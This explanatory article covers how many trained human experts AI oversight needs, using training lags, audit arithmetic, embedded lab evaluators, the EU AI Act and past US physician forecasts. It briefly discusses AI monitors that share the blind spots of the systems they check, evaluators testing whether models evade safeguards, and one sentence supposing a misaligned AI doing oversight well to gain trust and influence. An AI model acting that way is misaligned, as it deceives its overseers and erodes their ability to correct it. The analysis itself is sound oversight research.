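# How to keep enough trained human experts to oversee AI

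## What does it take to keep a supply of human experts for overseeing AI?

Human oversight of AI means people checking what an AI system does, with the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. In fields such as medicine, mathematics and engineering, much of this checking falls to domain experts, such as radiologists or mathematicians, who trained in the field where the AI works rather than in AI. Training one takes about a decade, so governments, universities, hospitals and firms set the number of training places years before they can know how many experts they will need.

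American medical school usually takes four years, and residency, the supervised specialist training that follows, takes three to seven, according to *The Road to Becoming a Doctor*, by the AAMC, the association of American medical schools. A fellowship in a subspecialty can add one to three more. A student who started medical school in 2026 and chooses one of the longer specialties will therefore finish training in the late 2030s. By then, according to many forecasts, AI will do much of the specialist's work, though others put that date far later. If the earlier forecasts are right, the student may qualify for a job that no longer exists. If they are wrong but medical schools have cut class sizes because of them, hospitals will lack people who can tell when the AI has made a mistake.

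### What oversight asks of a domain expert

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor an AI system and to intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The aim is to make harm rarer and less severe. The paper's worked example is software that marks suspected bleeding in head CT scans and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor reads the scan with those marks in view and decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the software's performance.

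The domain expert audits samples of finished work, judges borderline cases, corrects wrong outputs before they do harm, and takes responsibility for the result. An AI engineer measures the system's performance over many cases, traces technical faults, and retrains the model when its accuracy slips. An engineer who finds that errors have doubled since last year may still need a radiologist to say which of two readings of a scan is right, and the radiologist may not know why the software failed. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a radiologist who overrides false alarms may also report the pattern to the developers.

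*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) allows for overseers who are not domain experts but have learned to detect AI failures. But monitoring and intervening take expert judgment, so domain experts typically fill the role alongside such specialists, according to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025). The same paper says an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which an exhausted or drunk overseer lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. Professional training mostly supplies the knowledge, so training enough experts is only part of what good oversight requires. The means to intervene come from the employer, and Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm but give them no real ability to prevent it.

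The European Union's AI Act will soon add a legal demand for trained overseers. *Article 14* obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and halt them. Recital 73 adds that overseers should have "the necessary competence, training and authority". According to an annotated edition of *Article 14*, the requirements start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A student who began a medical degree in 2026 will still be in training on both dates.

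Some people argue that better alignment, meaning AI systems that reliably do what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. They expect to achieve it through preference-based training, in which people rate a system's outputs and developers train it to produce more like the ones that score well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) replies that this method is only as good as the raters. If reliance on AI has weakened their judgment, training on their approval will favour systems that weaken it further, so somebody has to audit the ratings against an independent measure of oversight quality. This argument holds as long as developers rely on human ratings, but it leaves open how many auditors they need and how many of those must be domain experts.

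### How long the training takes

The training lag is the number of years between starting training and working as a qualified expert. Published figures for a single profession can differ widely because the count can start at different points.

Training as a radiologist in the United States takes five years after medical school, one of general clinical work and four of radiology, and most trainees add a fellowship year, according to the American Medical Association's *Radiology-Diagnostic*. A student who enters medical school in 2026 and takes this route will qualify in 2035 or 2036. The American College of Radiology's *What Is a Radiologist?* puts the whole education at 13 years or more, a total that adds up only if it includes four years of college before medical school. In the UK, the specialist stage of radiology training averaged 5.8 years in 2021–25, up from 5.3 in 2006–10, partly because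 more trainees work part-time, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, to which every UK radiology department replied. Srinivasa, Lovibond and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Estimating the future UK consultant physician workforce in relation to projected demand* that British consultant physicians, the senior hospital doctors in fields such as cardiology, take an average of 16.7 years from entering medical school to reach a consultant post.

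A research mathematician needs a doctorate. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Mathematics and statistics research doctorate recipients* covers everyone who earned one in the United States in 2024. The 921 new doctors of mathematics took a median of 6.0 years from starting graduate school and 6.7 years from their bachelor's degree, and their median age was 29. Counting a four-year bachelor's degree, that comes to ten to eleven years. Many then spend several more years in temporary research posts before they work independently.

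Engineers qualify soonest. IEEE's *PE Certification Your Guide to Licensure* (2025) says that American engineers need an accredited bachelor's degree, a pass in a fundamentals exam, and then typically four years of increasingly responsible work. NSPE, the national society of licensed engineers, adds that candidates usually do this work under a licensed engineer and in most cases take a second exam at the end. The whole process takes about eight years.

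Trainees in all these professions spend much of their time in supervised practice rather than lectures. Residents treat patients under senior physicians, doctoral students work on problems with a supervisor, and engineering graduates work for a licensed engineer. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, skill that nobody can fully write down and that people pick up by working beside someone who has it. A university can add lecture seats fairly quickly, but adding supervisors is harder because they too need a decade of training.

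### How the number of experts changes

Workforce planners call the number of qualified experts working at a given time the stock. The intake is the number of people who start training in a year, and attrition is the share of the stock that leaves the profession each year, through retirement or for any other reason. One identity connects them:

*next year's stock = this year's stock + new graduates − leavers*

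New graduates are the people who started training one full training period ago, minus those who dropped out. The number of people admitted this year therefore does not change the number of trained experts this year.

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts, with 30 graduates and 30 leavers a year. Training takes ten years, and everyone who starts it finishes. The stock of experts stays at 1,000. If the government doubles the intake to 60, the stock stays the same for ten years, because the people graduating in those years started before the decision. In the eleventh year 60 people graduate and 30 leave, so the stock rises to 1,030. It passes 1,100, a gain of 10%, only in the fourteenth year. The table compares this with two other possible first-year decisions: closing all training places, or persuading ten of the 30 yearly leavers to stay.

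| End of year | Intake doubled | Intake stopped | Ten fewer leavers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 11 | 1,030 | 970 | 1,110 |
| 14 | 1,120 | 880 | 1,140 |
| 20 | 1,300 | 700 | 1,200 |

For the first ten years, the number of working experts is the same whether the intake of trainees is doubled or abolished. Anyone who judged either policy by that number would learn nothing until it was too late to change the next ten graduating classes. Keeping experts in the profession raises the number immediately, although doubling the intake raises it more after the fifteenth year. The table assumes that a fixed number of experts leave each year to keep the sums simple. If 3% leave each year instead, doubling the intake still takes the total past 1,100 in the fourteenth year. The total then grows more and more slowly towards 2,000, reaching 1,500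 in about the thirty-third year.

These round numbers are close to those of a real profession. The Royal College of Radiologists put attrition among British consultant radiologists at 3.1% in 2025. Real inflows are more complicated. Of the British radiologists who finished training in 2022, 78% held a consultant post in the National Health Service (NHS) three years later. Experts also arrive from abroad, and *A dynamic, multi-professional, needs-based simulation model*, a planning tool for health workers, counts them as an inflow alongside local graduates. Recruiting abroad is the quickest way for one country to add experts, but it adds none to the world's total. Supply also depends on the hours experts work, which the US Health Resources and Services Administration's physician model, documented in HRSA (2025), estimates separately from headcount. In Britain, 41% of consultant radiologists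 now work less than full time.

Srinivasa and colleagues did this calculation in detail for British consultant physicians, following people year by year from medical school. Their model, started from 2019 data, came within 2 to 4% of the actual number of consultants in 2023. This is a weak test, because nearly everyone who could qualify by 2023 was already in training in 2019. In their main projection, the NHS is short of about 11,000 full-time consultants in 2048 if demand grows by 2.4% a year. Raising medical school places from around 10,000 a year to 17,000 by 2031 would add consultants only after 2035 and leave the NHS 9,000 short. Keeping more young doctors in training would take effect after about five years and cut the shortage further, to 7,500.

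Both measures together reduce the gap to 5,000 consultants. But if demand grows by 1.8% a year instead of 2.4% over the 25 years, the same measures produce about 2,000 more consultants than there is paid work for. AI could plausibly shift yearly growth in the demand for experts by more than this 0.6-percentage-point difference, in either direction.

### Where supply can fail

The supply of experts fails if too few people enter training, if trainees do not acquire the skill, or if skilled people leave.

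A profession may take in too few people even when many want to join, because training places are scarce. British radiology had about 11 applicants for each training place in 2025, up from four in 2013, while the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that there were 32% fewer consultants than safe care requires. English hospital trusts must pay half the yearly cost of a training post and do not always take up the posts on offer. In the United States, the Association of American Medical Colleges reports that teaching hospitals spend $26.49 billion a year on the direct costs of training residents, of which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, covers 24%. Both bodies are campaigning for more training money, so their estimates of need deserve some caution, but cost limits the number of training places however many doctors are needed.

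Outside medicine, people often train by working in a junior job, and no public body decides how many of those jobs there are. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms which cut junior posts because AI can do beginners' tasks save money now but reduce their future supply of senior staff. Each firm still has some reason to make the cuts, because a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. As a precedent, the paper cites ageing computer systems that organisations still depend on but hardly anyone knows how to maintain.

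A profession can also fill every place and still lack expertise, because the stock identity counts people, not their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of drafting them. The lawyer may lose the feel for what a contract has left out. A trainee doing the same work might never develop it, and counting years of training would not reveal the gap. Many American medical schools are moving to a system in which students advance once they have shown they can do a task safely, which would at least give a school a chance to notice missing skills.

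Departures do more damage than the drop in headcount suggests. Of the consultant radiologists who left the NHS in 2025, 77% were under 60, and the median age was 50. In the identity, one new graduate offsets one of these leavers, but a new graduate can't replace a consultant in a hospital, especially for auditing other people's work, which Gaube and colleagues assign to a senior radiologist in their example.

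Experts are trained by other experts, so a shortage of experts is also a shortage of teachers. British consultant radiologists spend 23% of their time teaching or supervising. They spend most of that time reporting scans with a trainee present, so patients still get some benefit from it. If the number of trainees doubled and each received the same attention, the share would rise to roughly 46% and stay there for years before the first additional trainees qualified. Departments with a backlog of scans are under pressure to teach less. In the 2025 census, 83% of the directors of British radiology departments were concerned that staff shortages were affecting training, and one trainee reported very little one-to-one time with consultants during the whole programme. Temporary staff fill some of the gaps in the rota, but they contribute less to teaching. In the example of the 1,000 experts, a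 government that stopped the intake and changed its mind in year 20 would have 700 people left to do the work and teach their successors, and would wait ten more years for the first graduates.

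## How much expert work does overseeing AI need, and how much can machines take over?

How many experts oversight needs depends mostly on how much of the AI's output they look at. The arithmetic is simple:

*experts needed = outputs per year × share reviewed × hours per review ÷ working hours per expert*

Suppose AI software reads 10 million medical images a year, a radiologist takes six minutes to check one reading, and each radiologist has 1,500 hours a year for this work. Checking every reading would take a million hours a year, or about 667 radiologists. Checking 2% would take 20,000 hours, or about 13 radiologists. A health ministry that planned for 2% and later decided to check everything would need fifty times as many radiologists, and training the extra radiologists would take a decade.

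The time per check and the number of scans can also change. If better software cuts each check from six minutes to one, full review takes 111 radiologists. If cheap AI readings lead doctors to order five times as many scans, full review at six minutes each takes 3,333. If both happen, it takes 556, not far from the original 667.

### Checking every output or auditing a sample

Somebody has to look at each of the software's readings to stop errors before they reach a patient, so the work grows with the number of readings. A sample is enough to estimate how often the software errs, and its size hardly depends on how many readings there are.

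Say the software mistakes an old fracture for a new one once in 1,000 readings. The chance that a reviewer sees no such error in *n* randomly chosen readings is 0.999 to the power *n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. So 3,000 reviews give a 95% chance of seeing at least one, whether the software produces 100,000 readings a year or ten billion. Those reviews would take 300 hours, a fifth of one radiologist's working year. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the sample needed, which is about 3*N* for an error that occurs once in *N* outputs.

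However, software that reads adults' chest X-rays well may fail on children's, and 3,000 readings drawn at random from a general hospital may include few children. An auditor who wants the same assurance for each specialty or patient group needs 3,000 reviews for each. Covering every combination of ten kinds of scan and five patient groups would take 150,000. The auditor may also have to repeat the reviews when developers update their software. Some errors matter even if they are much rarer than one in 1,000, and checking for those takes larger samples.

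| Work on 10 million readings a year | Reviews a year | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, error occurs once in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.2 |
| 50 samples, one for each combination | 150,000 | 10 |
| 50 samples every quarter | 600,000 | 40 |
| 50 samples every quarter, error occurs once in 10,000 | 6,000,000 | 400 |
| Review of every reading | 10,000,000 | 667 |

A demanding audit can therefore take more than half as many people as full review. Finding one error also gives only a rough estimate of its rate. To estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within about 20%, reviewers must find about 100 errors, which takes 100,000 reviews, or the work of nearly seven radiologists, for each group.

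All this assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they miss half, 3,000 reviews give only a 78% chance of catching one, the auditor needs 6,000 to get back to 95%, and the error rate in the audit report is half the true one. If reviewers can't recognise a kind of error at all, no sample size will reveal it. In a full review of 10 million readings with one error in 1,000, there are 10,000 errors, and 667 radiologists who miss half would let 5,000 through. Adding a second reader for every reading would double the staff to 1,333. This would cut the missed errors to 2,500 if the second reader caught half of those the first missed, but it wouldn't reduce them at all if both readers missed the same errors because those are the hard ones to see.

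Reviewers also miss errors that are easy to find. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained fabricated citations that three to five expert reviewers had overlooked. Anyone can look up a reference, but the reviewers had many papers and little time. Cao also cites an estimate that peer review took more than 100 million hours worldwide in 2020, equivalent to the full-time work of about 67,000 people at 1,500 hours each.

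Cao's explanation is that evaluators inspect work closely only if their ability to tell good from bad, multiplied by what the difference is worth, exceeds the cost of inspection. Cao developed this rule for distinguishing work based on long human learning from easily produced imitations, but similar reasoning applies to checking for errors. Suppose a check costs $20, the software gets one reading in 1,000 wrong, and the reviewer catches half the errors. Each check then prevents an average of 1/2,000 of an error, so it pays for itself only if an error does at least $40,000 of harm. If the software improves to one error in 10,000 readings, the threshold rises to $400,000. As AI becomes more accurate, paying people to check it becomes harder to justify, even if each remaining error does as much harm as before.

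Penalties, by contrast, encourage expert review. Cao finds that doctors still review AI-drafted hospital summaries because patients' safety is at stake, and that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts have punished other lawyers for filing invented citations. Governments and courts can therefore raise the share of output that experts review much faster than medical schools can supply the reviewers.

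### Who does this work now

Few outside evaluators now work within AI laboratories. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and sees roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what qualifies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise.

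METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Even this small effort led METR to disagree in part with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the underlying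 research.

OpenAI named four organisations as embedded assessors in November 2026 (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, and Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce says OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and that their access is not comparable to an employee's (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem free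 to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

More such jobs are on the way. Six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, have promised that by 31 December 2026 they will set up in-house teams to oversee the safety of their models and engage outside auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The promise is part of the White House accord on AI, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. If each company's auditor sent a team as large as METR's, the six audits would need 36 people.

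Nearly all these evaluators are experts in AI. They study whether a model deceives its developers or evades monitoring, and a domain expert such as a radiologist could contribute little to that work. Of the organisations Anthropic names, SecureBio, which works on biological threats, comes closest to supplying domain experts. The oversight jobs that could number in the hundreds or thousands are in hospitals, banks and public agencies, where AI makes decisions about individual people.

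In the European Union, the AI Act will govern many AI oversight jobs. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to override or halt a high-risk system, notice when it behaves oddly, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this task to qualified people.

The Act sets a minimum number of overseers in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In all other cases, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. A hospital group with 10 million AI readings could argue that 13 radiologists are enough to meet this standard, while a regulator could demand far more.

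None of these duties applies before December 2027. A 2026 amendment postponed the first of them by 16 months but left their content unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendment only gave Brussels more time. Employers still don't know what they will have to staff for.

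### The case that machines will take over

Emre Kazim argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that human review is too slow for much of what AI now does. Kazim co-founded Holistic AI, which sells tools for governing AI. He notes that one fraud-detection model may judge millions of transactions an hour. At one million an hour and one minute per check, full review would take about 97,000 people. Kazim proposes that independent AI systems monitor the ones doing the work and pass serious cases to people, who would set the rules and answer for failures.

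Sampled audits provide some real oversight, though Kazim also claims they provide none. One person could check a sample of 3,000 transactions in 50 hours and find most of the common faults. But sampled audits can't stop a failure that unfolds in seconds, such as a crash in an automated market. Kazim is right that only another machine is quick enough to do that.

Mathematics shows how completely a machine can take over checking. A proof in the language Lean spells out every step so that a small program, the kernel, can confirm that it follows from earlier steps and the basic axioms. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It ran to 17 million lines, which would take a human checker about 189 working years at a line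 a minute. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the Lean community ran several independent checks and certified the proof the day after its release.

The kernel applies the same fixed rules to every line, so it needs no mathematical talent to check the work of a far more capable author. How persuasive a false argument is makes no difference to the check. Medicine has no equivalent, because no fixed set of rules can establish from a scan alone that a shadow is a tumour.

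In medicine, the case for machines is instead their accuracy. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and physicians who could consult reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Simulated cases leave out examining the patient, and specialists might have done better than generalists on problems in their own field. Still, the gap of 47 percentage points on the very hard cases makes it hard to assume that a physician can check the system's work.

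AI can also save experts' time without replacing them, by choosing which cases they review. In the earlier example of 10 million readings with 10,000 errors, a random 2% sample contains about 200 errors. We assume for now that experts recognise every error they see. If a second AI system instead picked out the 2% of readings it rated most likely to be wrong, and these included 8,000 of the errors, the same 13 radiologists would find 40 times as many. Experts would still have to audit the readings that the second system passed, of which one in 4,900 would be wrong. One more radiologist could check 14,700 of these at random in a year, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If checkers this good exist, 14 radiologists could find about 80% of the errors that 667 would find by reviewing every reading.

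### What people would still have to judge

Some AI researchers think that forecasts of automation give too little weight to the work of overseeing AI. They expect that people will still want domain experts to audit AI systems, keep long projects on course, decide what the systems should aim for and answer for the results. They also expect demand for these experts to grow as more organisations see that AI needs supervision. The usual precedent is farming, where most jobs disappeared and people found other work.

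The objection is that AI may do the new jobs better too. Farm workers moved to jobs that machines could not yet do, but AI could be better than people at auditing as soon as auditors are needed. A misaligned system might also do oversight work very well for a while, because doing so would win it trust and influence. So the need for oversight will keep experts employed only if people do some of the work better than AI, or if other people won't accept some of it from a machine.

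Experts will probably still need to decide whether the AI has answered the right question. Lean, a proof checker, can confirm that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but a person has to confirm that the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis and not a weaker statement that resembles it. The statement may be only a few lines of a 17-million-line proof, so a handful of mathematicians can check it if they know the subject thoroughly.

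A proof about quantum physics needed more of this judgment. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had confirmed the steps, but experts in the field had to judge whether the result was the one physicists and mathematicians had been looking for. Five outside experts accepted it in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they also object that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on. Such work may keep a few leading specialists busy, but it does not justify training thousands.

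In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, twenty-five in all, accept that AI can solve major problems. But they argue that mathematicians seek understanding, and that a solved problem is only a proxy for it. They say that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Their argument is about the purpose of mathematics, so it would hold even if every AI proof were correct. It gives universities a reason to keep training mathematicians, many of whom now doubt that they have a future in academic work, but it doesn't show that anyone will pay for the understanding.

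The same issue arises with MAI-DxO's 83%. The figure is meaningful only because doctors had already established the right diagnosis in each case and someone had decided to score the system on naming the disease. A hospital might care more about how many needless tests the system orders, or whether it detects when a frightened patient leaves something out.

There is some direct evidence that AI is still weak at this kind of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff were judging their own speciality and may prefer designs like their own, but that preference alone can't easily explain why they found none useful. The weakness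 may not last. METR earlier found that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled about every four months, though mostly on tasks that a computer can score. Ross King, who built some of the first robot scientists, expects machines to automate most of science. But in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), he still rates people as better at moral responsibility and at picking out questions that are "important rather than merely tractable".

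AI checkers may also make the same mistakes as the systems they check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and more accurate models tended to have more similar errors. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors that it wouldn't make itself, but would make half of the 10,000 errors in the 10 million readings. It would catch 4,500 errors and miss 5,500, rather than the 1,000 that its makers might promise. Its users wouldn't know, because both systems agree on those readings. Experts therefore need to review some of the cases on which the machines agree, even though a system designed to save their time would never send them those cases.

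People may also insist that a human be responsible for the result, however good the machines are. Kazim, who wants AI to do the monitoring, still writes that "There is no accountability without humans." An injured patient wants someone who can explain what happened and whom a court can hold responsible, and some countries require a radiologist to sign each report. This keeps people employed, but not necessarily many. If radiologists spent ten seconds glancing at and signing each reading, 19 of them could sign all 10 million. They would be responsible for about 10,000 errors a year, with almost no chance of finding them.

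### Can a less accurate person correct the system?

On Microsoft's hard cases, MAI-DxO gets 83 out of every 100 right and the physician 36. If their errors are independent, only the machine is right in about 53 cases, and only the physician is right in about six. A physician who overrides the machine at every disagreement gains those six and loses the 53. One who overrides it only when sure could raise the total from 83 to as much as 89. So a less accurate person can improve on a more accurate system, but only by knowing when to override it. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the cases the machine gets wrong are likely to be hard for the physician too.

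Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, when AI was much weaker than it is today, so AI is probably now more accurate than people on more tasks.

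Doctors have had the same difficulty. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Access to a model that outperformed them barely improved the physicians' scores, though they had no special training in how to use it.

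If these results carry over to hospitals, having a doctor approve or change every AI diagnosis will do more harm than good once the AI is clearly better than the doctor. That would remove much of the demand for the 667 radiologists, but not for the auditors, who can use evidence that the AI did not have. A radiologist who compares last year's readings with biopsies, operations and later scans doesn't need to read images better than the software. The comparison takes medical knowledge, since a biopsy can miss the tumour and a later scan can show disease that developed after the first. It also takes time, because an early cancer that the software missed may not become apparent for years. In the first months of a new version, the only available check is therefore a second reading of the same image by a person or another machine.

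## Why did forecasts of physician supply go wrong?

Checking 10 million AI readings a year could take 13 radiologists or 667, depending on how many of the readings they look at. American health planners have spent decades trying to forecast a much less uncertain number, how many physicians the country will need in ten or twenty years. In the mid-1990s most of them expected a large surplus, and by 2005 most expected a large shortage. They forecast the number of physicians fairly accurately but made larger errors in forecasting how much work those physicians would have.

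### From surplus to shortage

In 1976 the federal government set up the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC) to work out how many physicians the country needed in each specialty. The committee reported in September 1980. According to the Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996), the committee forecast a surplus of 70,000 physicians in 1990 and 145,000 in 2000, when it expected a total of 643,000.

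GMENAC asked medical schools to admit at least 10% fewer students by 1984 than they had in 1978. Classes had grown since 1978, so this meant a 17% cut from the 1980–81 intake. The committee also wanted no new medical schools and tight limits on the entry of doctors trained abroad. The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, replied that schools could choose to shrink, but that ten-year forecasts were too imprecise to justify an across-the-board cut.

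The schools that award the MD degree stopped growing but did not make that cut. They had 65,189 students in 1980–81 and about 66,000 twenty years later, according to *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004). Schools of osteopathic medicine, which also train fully licensed physicians, more than doubled their enrolment over the same period, to 10,817. Hospitals also took in more doctors trained abroad. The Institute of Medicine counted 12,433 of them in American residencies and fellowships in 1988 and 22,706 in 1993.

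In the 1990s, forecasters expected managed care to reduce the need for physicians. Under managed care, an insurer limits which doctors its members can see and which treatments it will pay for. The strictest plans, health maintenance organisations (HMOs), used fewer specialists than the rest of American medicine. In 1994, Jonathan Weiner calculated how many physicians the country would need if 40 to 65% of Americans belonged to managed care plans, and forecast a surplus of 165,000 by 2000.

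California Healthline's *Physician Surplus* lists three lower forecasts for the same year. The Council on Graduate Medical Education (COGME), a federal advisory body, expected 80,000 too many physicians, and the federal Bureau of Health Professions expected 73,000. Richard Cooper of the Medical College of Wisconsin expected only 31,000 and thought the surplus would shrink sharply after 2010. These totals could hide shortages. COGME's 2000 update combined a surplus of 115,000 specialists with a shortage of about 35,000 generalists.

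Medicare paid hospitals for the residents they trained, which gave them a reason to keep adding places. In 1996 the Institute of Medicine recommended that the government limit the number of residents it funded and that no new medical schools open. The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 broadly capped the number of residents Medicare would fund at each hospital at its 1996 level. Hospitals could still train more at their own expense. The cap remains, though Congress has allowed exceptions. In November 2026 the government distributed the last of the extra places created by a 2021 law, according to the AAMC's *CMS Announces Distribution of Last Medicare-Supported Graduate Medical Education Residency Positions*.

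Opinion shifted toward predicting a shortage after 2002, when Cooper and colleagues published a forecast based on economic growth. In *Weighing the Evidence for Expanding Physician Supply*, Cooper (2004) predicted a shortage of as many as 200,000 physicians by 2020 or 2025, a fifth of the number needed. COGME, which had spent the previous decade recommending fewer residents, drafted a report in 2004 that forecast a shortage of 85,000 physicians by 2020 and called for 15% more medical students. American Medical News (2005) reported a federal forecast that the shortage in 2020 would be between 51,000 and 228,000 physicians.

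Forecasters still expect a shortage but disagree about its size. In March 2024 the AAMC forecast a US shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AAMC Predicts Significant Physician Shortage by 2036* (2024). The AAMC's previous report forecast a shortage of up to 124,000 by 2034. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) forecast a shortage of 187,130 in 2037, more than twice the AAMC's highest figure for 2036. HRSA's newest forecast, from December 2025, is a shortage of 141,160 in 2038, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*.

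### What each method assumed

*Physician supply forecast* (Roberfroid, Leonard and Stordeur, 2009) reviews how planners estimate the number of physicians a country will need. A needs-based forecast starts from illness. GMENAC asked panels of experts how many people would have each disease, what share of them should see a physician and how long their care would take. Dividing the total hours of care by the hours one physician works gives the number of physicians needed.

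GMENAC told its panels to judge what should happen in 1990, and to assume that neither cost nor distance would keep anyone from care. The American College of Physicians thought this unrealistic. It also pointed out that some subspecialty panels had only one to three members, and that their answers depended heavily on who the members were. One panel concluded that the country would need 4,478 infectious disease specialists by 1990, while a second panel concluded from the same data that it would need 1,995.

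A demand-based forecast takes the rates at which people of each age and sex use care now and applies them to the expected population. This assumes that people currently get the right amount of care, and that a 70-year-old in twenty years will use about as much as a 70-year-old today. Planners can add expected changes in use, but they have to guess them. The federal forecast of 1988, which predicted a surplus of 70,000 physicians by 2000, assumed no changes in prices, incomes or disease that would significantly affect the use of care. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had warned about such assumptions in *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980), because even recent data reflect past policies rather than current ones.

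Benchmarking takes a place or organisation that manages with relatively few physicians and applies its staffing to everyone. Weiner used HMOs as the benchmark and adjusted their staffing to fit the whole population. Green and colleagues report that Weiner added 8% for differences in age and sex, 4% for poor and uninsured patients, and 10% for care that HMO members got outside their plans. Weiner then took off 15% because physicians employed by HMOs were less productive than others. Multiplied together, the adjustments raise the HMO figure by only 5%.

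If HMO members had in fact received 20% extra care outside their plans instead of 10%, the national requirement would have been 9% higher, or 45,000 more physicians for every 500,000 in the original estimate. HRSA later cited researchers who thought such forecasts had allowed too little for outside care and for differences in health between HMO members and other patients.

The simplest trend forecast keeps the number of physicians per person at its present level or extends its recent path. Cooper's version ties demand to economic growth. When the economy grew by 1%, health spending typically grew by 1.5% and the number of physicians by 0.75%, with delays of several years. Cooper assumed that the economy would grow by 2% a year per person after inflation, so demand for physicians per person would grow by 1.5% a year, or 35% over twenty years.

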